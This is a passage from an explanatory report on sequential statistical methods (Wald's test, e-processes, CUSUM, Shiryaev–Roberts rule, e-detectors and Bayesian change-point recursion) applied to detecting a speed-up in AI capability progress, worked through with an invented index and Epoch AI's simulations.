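| 3 | 2.07 | 1.645 | 2.12 | 2.26 |
| 4 | 2.67 | 1.645 | 2.12 | 1.96 |
| 5 | 3.02 | 1.645 | 2.12 | 1.75 |

Under either corrected rule, the forecaster announces the speed-up in quarter 4, one quarter later than without a correction. Pocock's rule detects a very large change sooner, while O'Brien and Fleming's saves most of the false-alarm budget for the end, when there is more data.

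The Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial, which tested propranolol on 3,837 patients, used the O'Brien–Fleming rule with seven planned looks. According to DeMets and Lan (1994), in *Interim Analysis*, the statistic reached 2.82 at the sixth look, against a cut-off of 2.23, and the organisers ended the trial almost a year early. But the rule assumed equal numbers of deaths between looks, and the monitoring board met on calendar dates. The rule also made no allowance for an extra meeting, had the board wanted one.

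Lan and DeMets solved this by fixing the rate of spending instead of the schedule. Let $t$ be the share of the planned data collected so far. The analyst chooses a function $\alpha^*(t)$ that rises from zero to the full budget $\alpha$ as $t$ goes from 0 to 1. At each look, the analyst sets the cut-off so that the chance of a first false alarm at that look equals the newly released part of the budget. Two of their functions roughly reproduce the older rules:

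$$\alpha^*_{\text{OF}}(t) = 2 - 2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{z_{\alpha/2}}{\sqrt{t}}\right), \qquad \alpha^*_{\text{P}}(t) = \alpha \ln\bigl(1 + (e-1)\,t\bigr)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96 for a 5% budget. Halfway through, the first function has spent about 0.6 percentage points of the 5, and the second has spent 3.1.

An analyst can now add or move a look at the data without breaking the guarantee on the false-alarm rate, provided the results so far don't influence the timing. DeMets and Lan report that deliberately exploiting the timing can at worst double the false-alarm rate, but that the effect is small with the usual spending functions.

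These methods suit a trial with a target number of patients. AI progress has no such target, so $t$ has no obvious meaning. A forecaster could decide to monitor the index for 20 quarters and spend the budget over that period, but none would be left for quarter 21.

### Wald's sequential test

The statistician Abraham Wald published a test that needs no end date: Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. It compares two precise claims, and the data determine how long it runs. After each result, the forecaster updates the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the data are if the pace has doubled than if it has not:

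$$\Lambda_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{f_1(x_i)}{f_0(x_i)}$$

Here $x_i$ is the gain in quarter $i$, and $f_0$ and $f_1$ are the bell curves for the baseline and the doubled pace. If $\Lambda_n$ reaches an upper bound $A$, the forecaster announces a speed-up. If it falls to a lower bound $B$, the forecaster concludes that the pace has not doubled. Otherwise the forecaster waits for another quarter.

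Logarithms turn the product into a sum. For two bell curves with means $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ and the same standard deviation $\sigma$, the squared terms cancel, and a gain of $x$ adds

$$\frac{\mu_1-\mu_0}{\sigma^2}\left(x - \frac{\mu_0+\mu_1}{2}\right) = \frac{3.75}{9}\,(x - 5.625) \approx 0.417\,(x-5.625)$$

A gain of 5.625 points is halfway between the two averages and favours neither claim. Anything higher counts towards a speed-up.

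The two bounds follow from the error rates that the forecaster will tolerate. Let $\alpha$ be the chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed, and $\beta$ the chance of missing a real doubling. Consider every possible run of results that ends at the upper bound. Each of these runs is at least $A$ times as probable under the doubled pace as under the baseline. Together they have probability $1-\beta$ under the doubled pace and $\alpha$ under the baseline, so $1-\beta \ge A\alpha$. The same argument for runs that end at the lower bound gives $\beta \le B(1-\alpha)$. Wald set both bounds at these limits:

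$$A = \frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}, \qquad B = \frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}$$

For example, if $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.10$, then $A = 18$ and $B \approx 0.105$. Their logarithms are 2.89 and −2.25.

| Quarter | Gain | Added to the log likelihood ratio | Total | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 7 | 0.57 | 1.15 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.99 | 2.14 | 8.5 |
| 4 | 9 | 1.41 | 3.54 | 34.5 |
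| 5 | 8 | 0.99 | 4.53 | 92.9 |

The total passes 2.89 in quarter 4, so the test stops there and the forecaster announces a speed-up without waiting for the fifth result.

Wald's bounds are approximate because the likelihood ratio usually jumps past a bound. Fischer and Ramdas (2024), in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*, point out that one of the two error rates can therefore slightly exceed its target. In the example, the false-alarm rate can be at most 5.6% and the miss rate at most 10.5%. The actual rates are only about 2.5% and 5%, because a single quarter often carries the total well past the bound. A forecaster who wants to guarantee that neither rate exceeds its target can use $1/\alpha$ and $\beta$ as the bounds. Their logarithms are 3.00 and −2.30, and the test still stops in quarter 4.

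The test's main advantage is speed. If the pace has doubled, it takes about four and a half quarters on average, while a fixed-length test with the same error rates needs nine. Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no test with error rates as low as these needs fewer observations on average, whichever of the two claims is true. Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, found a similar saving when they simulated tests of whether a coin lands heads 50% or 60% of the time. For error rates of 5%, Wald's test needed about 139 tosses, compared with 280 for a fixed-length test.

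Much of this advantage disappears if the truth lies between the two claims. When the simulated coin landed heads 55% of the time, Wald's test took 235 tosses on average and ended with a finding of bias in only about half the runs. The equivalent for the invented index is a pace 1.5 times the baseline, or an average gain of 5.625 points, at which the log likelihood ratio doesn't drift in either direction. The test then takes about seven quarters on average and ends in an announcement about 45% of the time. This matters for AI because the intervals around estimated speed-ups are wide.

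Wald's test also assumes the pace of progress stayed constant throughout the monitoring period. Detecting a speed-up that begins partway through, on an unknown date, requires a different kind of rule.

### Evidence that stays valid whenever one stops

The error guarantee in Wald's test holds only under one stopping rule. In practice, a forecaster may stop because a client wants an answer, or continue past the bound because another model is about to come out. E-processes are measures of evidence that remain valid in either case.

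They are easiest to understand as bets. Suppose the forecaster starts with \$1 and each quarter bets everything against the baseline. The bet multiplies the money by $f_1(x)/f_0(x)$, so it pays well if the gain looks more like a doubled pace. If nothing has changed, the average multiplier is

$$\int \frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)}\,f_0(x)\,dx = \int f_1(x)\,dx = 1$$

Under the baseline, the bets are therefore fair, and the forecaster cannot expect to profit from them, whatever the stopping rule. The forecaster's wealth in dollars equals Wald's likelihood ratio, so it is \$1.80 after one quarter and \$34.50 after four. A large profit is evidence that the baseline no longer holds.

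More generally, an e-process is a running measure of evidence that never goes below zero and has an average of at most 1 at any stopping time if nothing has changed. The mathematician Jean Ville showed in 1939 what this implies for false alarms. Suppose the forecaster stops as soon as the evidence $E_n$ reaches $1/\alpha$, and let $p$ be the chance that this ever happens under the baseline. The average evidence at the stopping time is then at least $p \times 1/\alpha$. It is also at most 1, so $p$ can be no larger than $\alpha$:

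$$P\bigl(E_n \ge 1/\alpha \text{ for some } n\bigr) \le \alpha$$

Under Ville's inequality, a threshold of 20 keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5%, no matter how many times the results are checked. In the invented example, the evidence passes 20 in quarter 4.

Ramdas and Wang show that a second team can also continue where the first one stopped, by designing a new test after seeing the earlier results and multiplying its evidence by the evidence already collected. For example, a forecaster could switch to a harder benchmark when scores on the old one reached their ceiling, provided the new bets were fair given everything known at the time of the switch.

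Evidence for a claim can weaken as new results arrive. If the invented index gained only 1 point in quarter 6, the likelihood ratio would fall from 93 to about 14. The announcement in quarter 4 would still have come from a procedure with a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, but anyone updating it honestly would report the lower ratio.

This flexibility causes some delay. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) notes that a nominal 5% test may have a true false-alarm rate of 3.2%, for example. For the invented index, the rate is about 2.4%, again because the evidence tends to jump past 20. Fischer and Ramdas reduce this delay by raising the bets just enough to use up the gap between the true rate and 5%. Their modified test never stops later than the original and keeps the same guarantee.

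The forecaster also has to decide what size of speed-up to bet on. One solution is to split the opening dollar equally among slope ratios of 1.5, 2 and 3 and add up the winnings. The total is then \$16.60 after quarter 4 and \$40.70 after quarter 5, so the evidence passes 20 one quarter later than it did with the whole dollar on a doubling, but the forecaster is more likely to detect a speed-up of some other size. Ramdas and colleagues stress that the forecaster has to choose the split before seeing the data. A forecaster who reported only the best of the three bets after seeing the results could have a false-alarm rate of up to 15%.

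### Dependent results

The example so far has assumed that quarters are independent. E-processes don't require this, but each bet must be fair given all the earlier results. To set fair odds, the forecaster has to know how one quarter's gain affects the next.

Fast quarters may tend to follow fast quarters even when the long-run pace is steady, perhaps because a surge in spending on computing power lasts for a year. If successive gains have a correlation of 0.5, a gain of 7 points raises the expected gain in the next quarter from 3.75 to about 5.4. A bet that ignores the correlation then returns \$1.62 per dollar on average, when it should return \$1. The forecaster can expect to make money even though the long-run pace has not changed, so Ville's inequality no longer applies.

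Measurement error has the opposite effect and makes false alarms less likely. If a lucky score puts the index 2 points too high, that quarter's gain is 2 points too large and the next one is 2 points too small, so the errors largely cancel in the running total. A few years of quarterly data aren't enough to tell reliably which kind of dependence is stronger.

Researchers use e-processes for the same problem in a simpler setting, testing models on benchmarks. *CELEUS* (2026) uses them to decide when an estimate of a single model's performance is precise enough to stop testing. According to the survey *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), sequential methods save the most effort when models differ clearly, and closely matched models may need almost the full benchmark.

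In *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied rankings that change as new test runs come in. They found that methods which treat every question as an independent observation can raise false alarms, for instance when the questions belong to the same conversation. On real benchmarks, such methods produced false claims of superiority even when a model was compared with itself. Their method groups related questions into blocks and treats each block as one observation. When the blocks may not be independent, they treat an entire run of the benchmark as one observation.

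Gao and colleagues also warn that nobody can confirm from the finished table of scores that the runs were independent. Two runs with different random seeds may still share a cache or the state of the provider's system. An evaluator can redesign and repeat the runs for a leaderboard, but a forecaster studying the pace of progress can't rerun the past year to get a second, independent set of model releases.

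### An uncertain baseline

The forecaster in the example knew that the baseline was 3.75 points a quarter. In practice, a forecaster has to estimate it. An estimate from eight earlier quarters with a standard deviation of 3 points would have a standard error of 1.06 points, so a true baseline of 4.5 would be unsurprising. If the true baseline is 4.5, the supposedly fair bet returns an average of \$1.37 per dollar each quarter when nothing has changed, and an initial \$1 grows to an average of about \$12 after eight quarters.

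An error in the standard deviation can do even more harm. If the true value is 4 points rather than the assumed 3, the same bet returns \$1.84 per dollar on average at the baseline pace, because large gains occur more often than the odds imply.

A forecaster can guard against the first problem by betting against many possible baselines at once and reporting the smallest of the resulting fortunes. Ramdas and colleagues describe this as one game against each version of the null hypothesis, the claim that nothing has changed. Suppose the baseline could be anywhere from 3.75 to 5 points a quarter. A baseline of 5 is the hardest to reject, and the likelihood ratio against it is only 5.3 after quarter 4 and 8.6 after quarter 5. If later gains matched the average so far, the ratio would pass 20 in quarter 7, three quarters later than in the original example.

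The extra delay comes from not knowing the baseline well, and it may be larger for real AI data because so few record-setting models came out before the estimated break in 2024. Extending the range upwards protects against more false alarms, but if the range includes the doubled pace, no amount of data at that pace will lead to an announcement.

### A hypothesis chosen after seeing the data

DeMets and Lan list a clearly stated question as a basic requirement for any interim analysis. In AI forecasting, the question often comes from the data. Somebody notices two fast quarters, wonders whether progress has sped up, and then includes those quarters in the test. Those quarters prompted the question because they looked unusual, so they can't count as fresh evidence.

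The simplest remedy is to drop the results that prompted the test and start again. If the forecaster thought of testing for a doubling only after seeing the first two gains of 7 points, they should reset the log likelihood ratio to zero at the end of quarter 2. It then rises to 0.99, 2.40 and 3.39 over the next three quarters, passing the bound in quarter 5 instead of quarter 4.

Ville's inequality lets a forecaster use the results so far to decide when to stop testing, but it doesn't protect against false alarms if the forecaster follows five indexes and reports only the one that moved most, or if a company publishes scores only for the models that did well.

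Todd's plan to wait for the next one or two big releases after Claude Mythos Preview was close to a fresh start, but so few releases provide little evidence. If each release has a 50% chance of landing above trend at the old pace and a 90% chance if the pace has doubled, as in the earlier four-model example, two above-trend releases give a likelihood ratio of only 3.2, and it would take six in a row to pass 20.

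## Detecting a change whose date is unknown

Wald's test assumes one constant pace, so it works poorly when the pace changes partway through the monitoring period. Suppose the forecaster in the invented example had started a year earlier and had seen gains of 4, 2, 5 and 3 points before the five fast quarters. The log likelihood ratio would have fallen below Wald's lower bound of −2.25 in the third quarter, and the forecaster would have concluded that the pace had not doubled and stopped monitoring. Continuing would not have helped much, because the fast quarters would first have had to offset the evidence for the old pace. The log likelihood ratio would have been −3.54 after the four slow quarters and only 0.99 after all five fast ones. A longer slow period would have left more evidence to offset.

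### Average run length

A monitoring rule has to stay alert indefinitely, which limits what it can promise about false alarms. If it can detect a change in year 30 about as quickly as in year 1, then a lucky run of results can set it off in any year, and given enough time one will. The chance of an eventual false alarm is 100%, so nobody can hold it to 5%. Statisticians instead specify the average run length (ARL), the average time until the first false alarm when nothing has changed:

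$$\text{ARL} = \mathbb{E}_\infty[T]$$

Here $T$ is the time of the announcement, and the subscript means that the change never comes.

A rule with an average run length of ten years can still raise a false alarm early. For most common rules, the time to a false alarm is close to exponentially distributed when the average is long. The chance of a false alarm is then about 10% in the first year and 63% over the ten years. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, points out that the criterion constrains only an average and can therefore hide early false alarms. In an extreme case, a forecaster could toss a coin in the first quarter, announce a speed-up on heads, and otherwise announce one in quarter 79. That rule has an average run length of 40 quarters, or ten years, but a 50% chance of a false alarm in the first quarter.

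### CUSUM

The statistician E. S. Page published the best-known monitoring rule in 1954, for quality control in factories. It is called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. For every quarter in which the change might have begun, it adds up the log likelihood ratio from that quarter onwards, and it keeps the largest total:

$$W_n = \max_{1 \le k \le n+1} \; \sum_{i=k}^{n} z_i, \qquad z_i = \ln\frac{f_1(x_i)}{f_0(x_i)}$$

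As before, $f_0$ and $f_1$ are the bell curves for the baseline and the doubled pace. When $k = n+1$, the sum is empty and counts as zero, so $W_n$ is never negative.

Nobody has to recompute all these sums each quarter. Wang and Xie (2022), in *Sequential change-point detection*, show that the formula reduces to

$$W_n = \max\{0,\; W_{n-1} + z_n\}, \qquad W_0 = 0$$

To update $W_n$, the forecaster adds the newest term to the previous value and replaces the result with zero if it is negative. The forecaster announces a change when $W_n$ reaches a cut-off $b$. The table applies this procedure to the extended example, where the extra year is labelled as quarters −3 to 0.

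| Quarter | Gain | $z$ | Total without resets | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 4 | −0.68 | −0.68 | 0 |
| −2 | 2 | −1.51 | −2.19 | 0 |
| −1 | 5 | −0.26 | −2.45 | 0 |
| 0 | 3 | −1.09 | −3.54 | 0 |
| 1 | 7 | 0.57 | −2.97 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 7 | 0.57 | −2.40 | 1.15 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.99 | −1.41 | 2.14 |
| 4 | 9 | 1.41 | 0.00 | 3.54 |
| 5 | 8 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 4.53 |

Because the resets discard the evidence from the slow year, CUSUM reaches the same value in quarter 5 as it would have without that year. The last reset also gives a rough estimate of when the change began, here the start of quarter 1.

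Under the baseline, each time the statistic leaves zero it behaves like a small Wald test that ends either at the cut-off $b$ or back at zero. By the argument behind Wald's upper bound, its chance of reaching $b$ is at most $e^{-b}$. A false alarm therefore takes at least $e^b$ such attempts on average, and each attempt lasts at least one quarter, so the average run length is at least $e^b$ quarters. A forecaster who wants an average of at least 40 quarters between false alarms can set $b = \ln 40 \approx 3.69$.

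### What a longer run length costs

The average size of $z$ after the change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$, a measure of how easily the data distinguish the new pace from the old. For two bell curves with the same standard deviation,

$$D = \frac{(\mu_1-\mu_0)^2}{2\sigma^2} = \frac{3.75^2}{2 \times 9} \approx 0.781$$

CUSUM therefore falls by 0.781 a quarter on average at the baseline pace, apart from the resets, and rises by 0.781 a quarter once the pace has doubled. Climbing to $b = \ln(\text{ARL})$ takes roughly

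$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\ln(\text{ARL})}{D}$$

No rule with the same average run length can have a much shorter worst-case delay when that run length is long.

| One false alarm in | Cut-off $b$ | Approximate delay | Observed gains reach the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 3.00 | 3.8 quarters | in quarter 4 |
| 10 years | 3.69 | 4.7 quarters | in quarter 5 |
| 100 years | 5.99 | 7.7 quarters | not by quarter 5 |

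Because of the logarithm, making false alarms ten times rarer always adds about the same delay, 2.9 quarters in this example. The size of the speed-up matters far more, since $D$ depends on its square. With one false alarm in ten years, a tripled pace takes a little over one quarter to detect. A slope ratio of 1.5 takes about 19 quarters, and a ratio of 1.3, the lower end of METR's range for Anthropic's recent models, takes about 52 quarters, or 13 years. These delays assume a rule tuned to the right ratio. With data this noisy, a forecaster can hope to detect a doubling in about a year but is unlikely to detect a 30% speed-up in time to act on it.

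These figures are first-order approximations, which become accurate as the average run length grows very large. As in Wald's test, the statistic tends to overshoot the cut-off, and Wang and Xie derive correction terms for this. A standard correction of this kind suggests that a cut-off of 3.69 would produce a false alarm about once in 50 years rather than once in ten, with an average delay of 5.3 quarters. A forecaster who wanted an average of ten years between false alarms could lower the cut-off to about 2.1, which would cut the delay to around 3.3 quarters.

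The correction lowers the cut-off for a true average of 100 years between false alarms from 5.99 to about 4.3, which the five observed gains pass in quarter 5. The "100-year" rule raises no alarm in the table only because its cut-off is stricter than a 100-year average requires. Anyone who plans to use CUSUM on a few years of data should estimate the run length by simulation, and should include the uncertainty about the baseline and the dependence between quarters, both of which this calculation ignores.

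### The Shiryaev–Roberts rule

CUSUM keeps only the most favourable starting date. The Shiryaev–Roberts rule, which dates from the 1960s, adds up the likelihood ratios for all of them:

$$R_n = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \prod_{i=k}^{n} \Lambda_i = (1 + R_{n-1})\,\Lambda_n, \qquad R_0 = 0$$

In this formula $\Lambda_i$ is the likelihood ratio for quarter $i$ alone. It is as if the forecaster added a new dollar to the winnings at the start of every quarter and bet the total on a doubled pace. The five gains multiply the money by 1.77, 1.77, 2.69, 4.08 and 2.69, so $R_n$ rises to 1.8, 4.9, 15.9, 69 and 188.

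If the rule makes an announcement once the forecaster's wealth reaches $A$ dollars, the average run length is at least $A$ quarters. The forecaster puts in one dollar per quarter, and the bets are fair if nothing has changed, so the average wealth at the announcement equals the average amount put in. That average is at least $A$ dollars, so the announcement comes after at least $A$ quarters on average. A cut-off of 40 therefore guarantees an average run length of at least ten years.

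With a cut-off of 40, the Shiryaev–Roberts rule announces a speed-up in quarter 4, one quarter before CUSUM, whose likelihood ratio was then only 34.5. But it also raises false alarms more often. Allowing for overshoot, its average run length is roughly 20 years, compared with about 50 for CUSUM. If the forecaster lowered CUSUM's cut-off to match the 20-year run length, CUSUM would also announce the speed-up in quarter 4.

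### In what sense each rule is best

Nobody can minimize the delay for every possible change date at once, so a claim that a rule is optimal depends on how the claimant measures delay. Two measures dominate the literature. Let $\nu$ be the last quarter before the change:

$$J_L(T) = \sup_{\nu}\; \operatorname{ess\,sup}\; \mathbb{E}_\nu\bigl[(T-\nu)^+ \mid x_1,\dots,x_\nu\bigr], \qquad J_P(T) = \sup_{\nu}\; \mathbb{E}_\nu\bigl[T-\nu \mid T > \nu\bigr]$$

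Gary Lorden's measure, $J_L$, is the average delay for the worst possible change date and the worst possible results before it. For CUSUM, the worst case is a change that comes when the statistic is at zero. Moshe Pollak's measure, $J_P$, also uses the worst change date but averages over the earlier results, given that the rule has not already raised a false alarm. $J_P$ is never larger than $J_L$.

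Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, proposed simple rules that come close to the best possible performance as the average run length grows. George Moustakides proved a stronger result for CUSUM in 1986. As *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) summarizes it, CUSUM is exactly optimal under Lorden's measure for any average run length. This result is more useful to AI forecasters than most theorems in the field because the run lengths forecasters can accept are tens of quarters rather than millions of observations.

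Pollak's measure proved harder to optimize. Pollak's *Optimal Detection of a Change in Distribution* (1985) derived an almost optimal rule by starting the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic at a suitable random value instead of zero. The difference between the rule's delay and the best possible delay approaches zero as the average run length grows. CUSUM also does well on this measure, but according to *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) it is optimal only in the limit of very rare false alarms.

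*Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009) explains that the original Shiryaev–Roberts rule, which starts at zero, is exactly optimal for a different measure, the sum of the delays over all possible change dates. The rule is also the best choice when the change lies far in the future and the forecaster restarts the rule after each of many false alarms.

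In *Pollak's Minimax Quickest Change Detection*, Tajer (2026) solved Pollak's problem for every finite average run length. The best rules update a statistic by $M_n = \omega_n + \Lambda_n M_{n-1}$ and announce a change when it passes the cut-off $b_n$. Both the amount added, $\omega_n$, and the cut-off can vary from step to step. Keeping them constant gives the Shiryaev–Roberts rule. In one model with yes-or-no observations, Tajer proved that the best varying rule beats every version of the Shiryaev–Roberts rule with a fixed cut-off.

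For AI progress, the choice between these rules matters less than their shared assumptions. The optimality results all assume that the forecaster knows the distribution of gains before and after the change, and that the new pace lasts. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* warns that the usual criteria may not suit temporary changes, where announcing a change after it has ended is a serious failure. A surge in AI progress that lasted only a year would often be over before the ten-year CUSUM rule signaled it.

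### E-detectors

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2023), in *E-detectors*, showed how to keep the guarantee on the average run length without knowing the exact distributions. An e-detector is a measure of evidence $M_n$ that starts at zero, never goes negative, and satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[M_\tau] \le \mathbb{E}[\tau]$$

for every stopping time $\tau$ and every distribution that counts as "no change". An e-process, the equivalent for a single test, has a fixed budget of one dollar, while the budget here grows by a dollar each quarter. If the forecaster makes an announcement when $M_n$ reaches $A$, the argument about counting dollars again gives an average run length of at least $A$.

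To build an e-detector, the forecaster starts a new e-process every quarter and either adds them, as in the Shiryaev–Roberts rule, or takes the largest, as in CUSUM. The results don't have to be independent or follow a bell curve, but the bets must not be profitable on average, given the results so far, under any baseline the forecaster wants to allow for. When both methods use the same cut-off $A$, Shin and colleagues recommend adding, because the sum is never smaller than the maximum and so reaches the cut-off at least as soon.

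Shin and colleagues tested the method on the basketball results of the Cleveland Cavaliers from 2010 to 2018. They defined the baseline as an average points difference of −1 or worse and looked for an improvement to better than +1. They assumed no particular distribution, only that no game would end with a difference of more than 80 points. With an average run length of at least 1,000 games, more than ten regular seasons, the detector signaled an improvement during the 2014–15 season, the first after LeBron James returned to the team. For an AI index, a similar limit on quarterly gains might be easier to defend than a bell curve with a known standard deviation, but quarterly data would provide only four observations a year, compared with 82 games in a basketball season.

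E-detectors also help when the size of the speed-up is unknown, because an average of several e-detectors is itself an e-detector. Suppose the forecaster splits each new dollar equally among bets on slope ratios of 1.5, 2 and 3. The combined Shiryaev–Roberts statistic for the five gains is 37 after quarter 4 and 90 after quarter 5, so it passes 40 one quarter later than the statistic for a doubling alone.

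The guarantee also covers early false alarms. Ramdas shows that the chance of one within the first $t$ quarters is at most $t/A$, so a cut-off of 40 keeps it at or below 10% in the first year. The coin-tossing rule exceeds this limit because its chance of a false alarm in the first quarter is 50%, and the limit is 2.5%. If the forecaster uses the results to decide when to stop monitoring, a similar limit applies, with the average length of monitoring in place of $t$. Ramdas also proves the converse, that any rule with this stronger guarantee is equivalent to some e-detector with a cut-off.

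A forecaster can still limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 5%. Shin and colleagues explain that this requires the opening stakes to total no more than a dollar over all time. For example, the forecaster could stake $1/(s(s+1))$ dollars in quarter $s$ and announce a change when the bets' combined value reached \$20. A change in quarter 1 would have 50 cents staked on it and take about 4.7 quarters to detect, while one in quarter 40 would have less than a tenth of a cent and take about 13 quarters. The delay keeps growing the later the change comes, so this guarantee suits a forecaster who expects a change soon.

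### When the baseline is unknown too

Most work on change detection requires a known baseline or at least a separate set of possible baselines. In *Sequential change-point detection when unknown parameters are present in the pre-change distribution*, Mei (2006) reversed the usual order by first fixing the acceptable delay for one particular new distribution, then trying to make false alarms as rare as possible under the possible old ones.

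Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, removed the separation between old and new distributions. Their detector treats every possible steady pace $R$ as a candidate baseline, runs a Shiryaev–Roberts detector against each, and reports the smallest result:

$$D_n = \inf_{R}\; \sum_{s=1}^{n} M^{R}_{s:n}$$

Here $M^{R}_{s:n}$ is the evidence against pace $R$ in the results from quarter $s$ to quarter $n$. The detector signals a change only when no single pace can account for all the results. It can be used without specifying in advance whether the change is a speed-up or a slowdown. With a cut-off of $A$, the average run length is at least $A$, and the chance of a false alarm within $m$ quarters is at most $m/A$.

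The drawback is that the detector has to learn the old pace from the same data it searches for a change. It would raise no alarm on the five gains alone, because a steady 7.8 points a quarter fits them well. Saha and Ramdas prove that their detector can match the first-order delay formula, $\ln A$ divided by the information per observation, but only if the run of data before the change is much longer than that delay.

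The fewer quarters of data a forecaster has from before a change, the longer the change takes to detect. Comparing the average of $n_0$ quarters at the old pace with the average of $n_1$ quarters at the new one gives roughly as much information as comparing $n_0 n_1/(n_0+n_1)$ quarters with a known baseline. The ten-year rule needed 4.7 quarters' worth. A forecaster with 20 earlier quarters would need about six fast quarters to reach that, and one with eight earlier quarters would need nearly 12. With four earlier quarters, no number of fast ones would be enough. AI has few record-setting results from before the 2024 break, so allowing for an unknown baseline could double the delay or prevent detection altogether.

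### Epoch AI's simulated accelerations

Epoch AI has tested how quickly its own data and methods could reveal a speed-up in AI progress. For *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues created artificial histories in which the pace of progress changed on a known date, then measured how long their procedure took to detect the change.

In a typical history, 600 models appear at random times between 2020 and 2030. Their ability rises linearly until the start of 2027, then several times as fast. The difficulty of 30 benchmarks keeps rising at the original pace. Each model takes a random quarter of the benchmarks, and the researchers discard scores below 5% or above 95%.

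The detection procedure uses only the scores. It estimates abilities as the Epoch Capabilities Index does, fits a bent line to the leading models, and reports an acceleration if the slope ratio exceeds a threshold. In the paper's main illustration, where the pace doubles, it reports the acceleration about three months after the break.

Ho and colleagues varied three features of the histories:

| Feature | Values tried | Effect on the time to detection |
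|---|---|---|
| Noise in the data | 0.5 to 4 times the usual level | 4.1 times as long, on average, at the highest level as at the lowest |
| Share of models that speed up | 25% or 100% | 27% shorter when all models speed up |
| Size of the speed-up | 2, 4 or 8 times the old pace | little difference |

In histories with no acceleration, the false-alarm rate averages 38% but ranges from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the observation window. The paper doesn't break the rate down further. Epoch AI's public summary of the work says the method can "reliably detect" a doubling within two to three months but doesn't mention the false-alarm rate.

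Even if the procedure caught every real doubling, an alarm would be only 2.6 times as probable after a doubling as without one. Someone who started at even odds would then be 72% confident that a doubling had occurred. The ratio would be about seven at the lowest false-alarm rate and less than two at the highest. Ho and colleagues describe their detection method as fairly ad hoc and suggest that sequential testing could improve it.

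The size of the speed-up has little effect on the detection delay, which is also a warning sign. CUSUM detects larger changes much sooner. A procedure that takes about as long to detect an eightfold speed-up as a doubling may be reacting partly to noise. Soon after a possible break, only a few models determine the new slope, so the estimated ratio can easily exceed the threshold by chance. This can also happen when there is no break, which would help explain the false alarms.

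On the real data, by contrast, the procedure would have missed the one speed-up for which there is good evidence. The slope rose from 0.352 units a year before April 2024 to 0.689 after it, a ratio of 1.95, which is below the threshold of 2. If the simulations used that threshold too, a true doubling exactly equals the threshold, so the procedure would detect it only about half the time, even with unlimited data.

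The average detection time also depends on low noise and frequent new models. The appendix gives a noise level of 0.05 units as an example, against progress of about 0.55 units a year. Three months after the rate of progress doubles, a new model would be about 0.14 units above the old trend, or nearly three times the noise. Some 15 models would have appeared by then, whereas real record-setting models arrive only a few times a year. The forecaster in the running example gets one noisy gain each quarter, so CUSUM takes more than a year to detect the change, compared with three months in the simulation.

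Ho and colleagues didn't report an average run length. A forecaster can't work out from a false-alarm rate of 38% per simulated history how often the procedure would raise a false alarm if rerun every month for ten years, and so can't compare the procedure directly with a CUSUM rule.

The simulations also leave out several ways real progress could differ from the assumed pattern. The simulated errors are independent and follow a bell curve, although three of the researchers' four tests on the real errors rejected that shape. The simulated histories contain no one-off jumps. Models appear at a steady average rate and get their scores immediately, whereas real testing has delays and gaps.

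Most importantly, every simulated acceleration is sudden. According to the public summary, real ones might be more continuous and need different methods. In Epoch AI's later comparison of curves, several that steepen smoothly predicted the real scores nearly as well as the best-fitting split, which gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. A gradual change is also harder for CUSUM to detect. Suppose the pace in the running example rose evenly over two years to twice the baseline, and each quarter's gain exactly matched the pace. CUSUM would stay at zero for the first year and pass the ten-year cut-off in quarter 11, compared with quarter 5 after a sudden doubling.

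## Probability cut-offs borrowed from recession forecasting

CUSUM and the Shiryaev–Roberts rule limit how often a forecaster raises false alarms, but they don't give the probability that a particular announcement is right. Calculating that probability requires an assumption, stated beforehand, about how often the pace of progress changes. Economists have used such probabilities since the 1980s to call US recessions from figures that statistical agencies later revise, so there is a long record of how those calls turned out.

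### Neftçi's recursion

In *Optimal prediction of cyclical downturns*, the economist Salih Neftçi (1982) treated a downturn as a switch, on an unknown date, from one distribution of economic data to another. CUSUM addresses the same problem, but Neftçi's forecaster also assigns a probability to the switch happening in each period, then tracks the posterior probability that it has already happened, given the data so far.

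Let $P_{n-1}$ be that probability at the end of last quarter, and let $\pi$ be the chance that the change comes in any given quarter if it hasn't come yet. Before looking at the new result, the forecaster adds the chance that the change came this quarter:

$$q_n = P_{n-1} + \pi\,(1-P_{n-1})$$

The new gain $x_n$ then shifts the probability towards whichever pace predicted it better, according to Bayes' rule:

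$$P_n = \frac{q_n f_1(x_n)}{q_n f_1(x_n) + (1-q_n) f_0(x_n)}$$

As before, $f_0$ and $f_1$ are the bell curves for the baseline and the doubled pace. The forecaster announces a change when $P_n$ reaches a cut-off fixed beforehand, such as 0.90.

In the running example, suppose the forecaster sets $\pi$ at 5%, or one change every five years on average, and is sure that the pace had not changed before quarter 1. The first gain of 7 points is 1.77 times as probable at the doubled pace, so

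$$P_1 = \frac{0.05 \times 1.77}{0.05 \times 1.77 + 0.95} \approx 0.09$$

| Quarter | Gain | Likelihood ratio for this gain | Probability before the result | Probability after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
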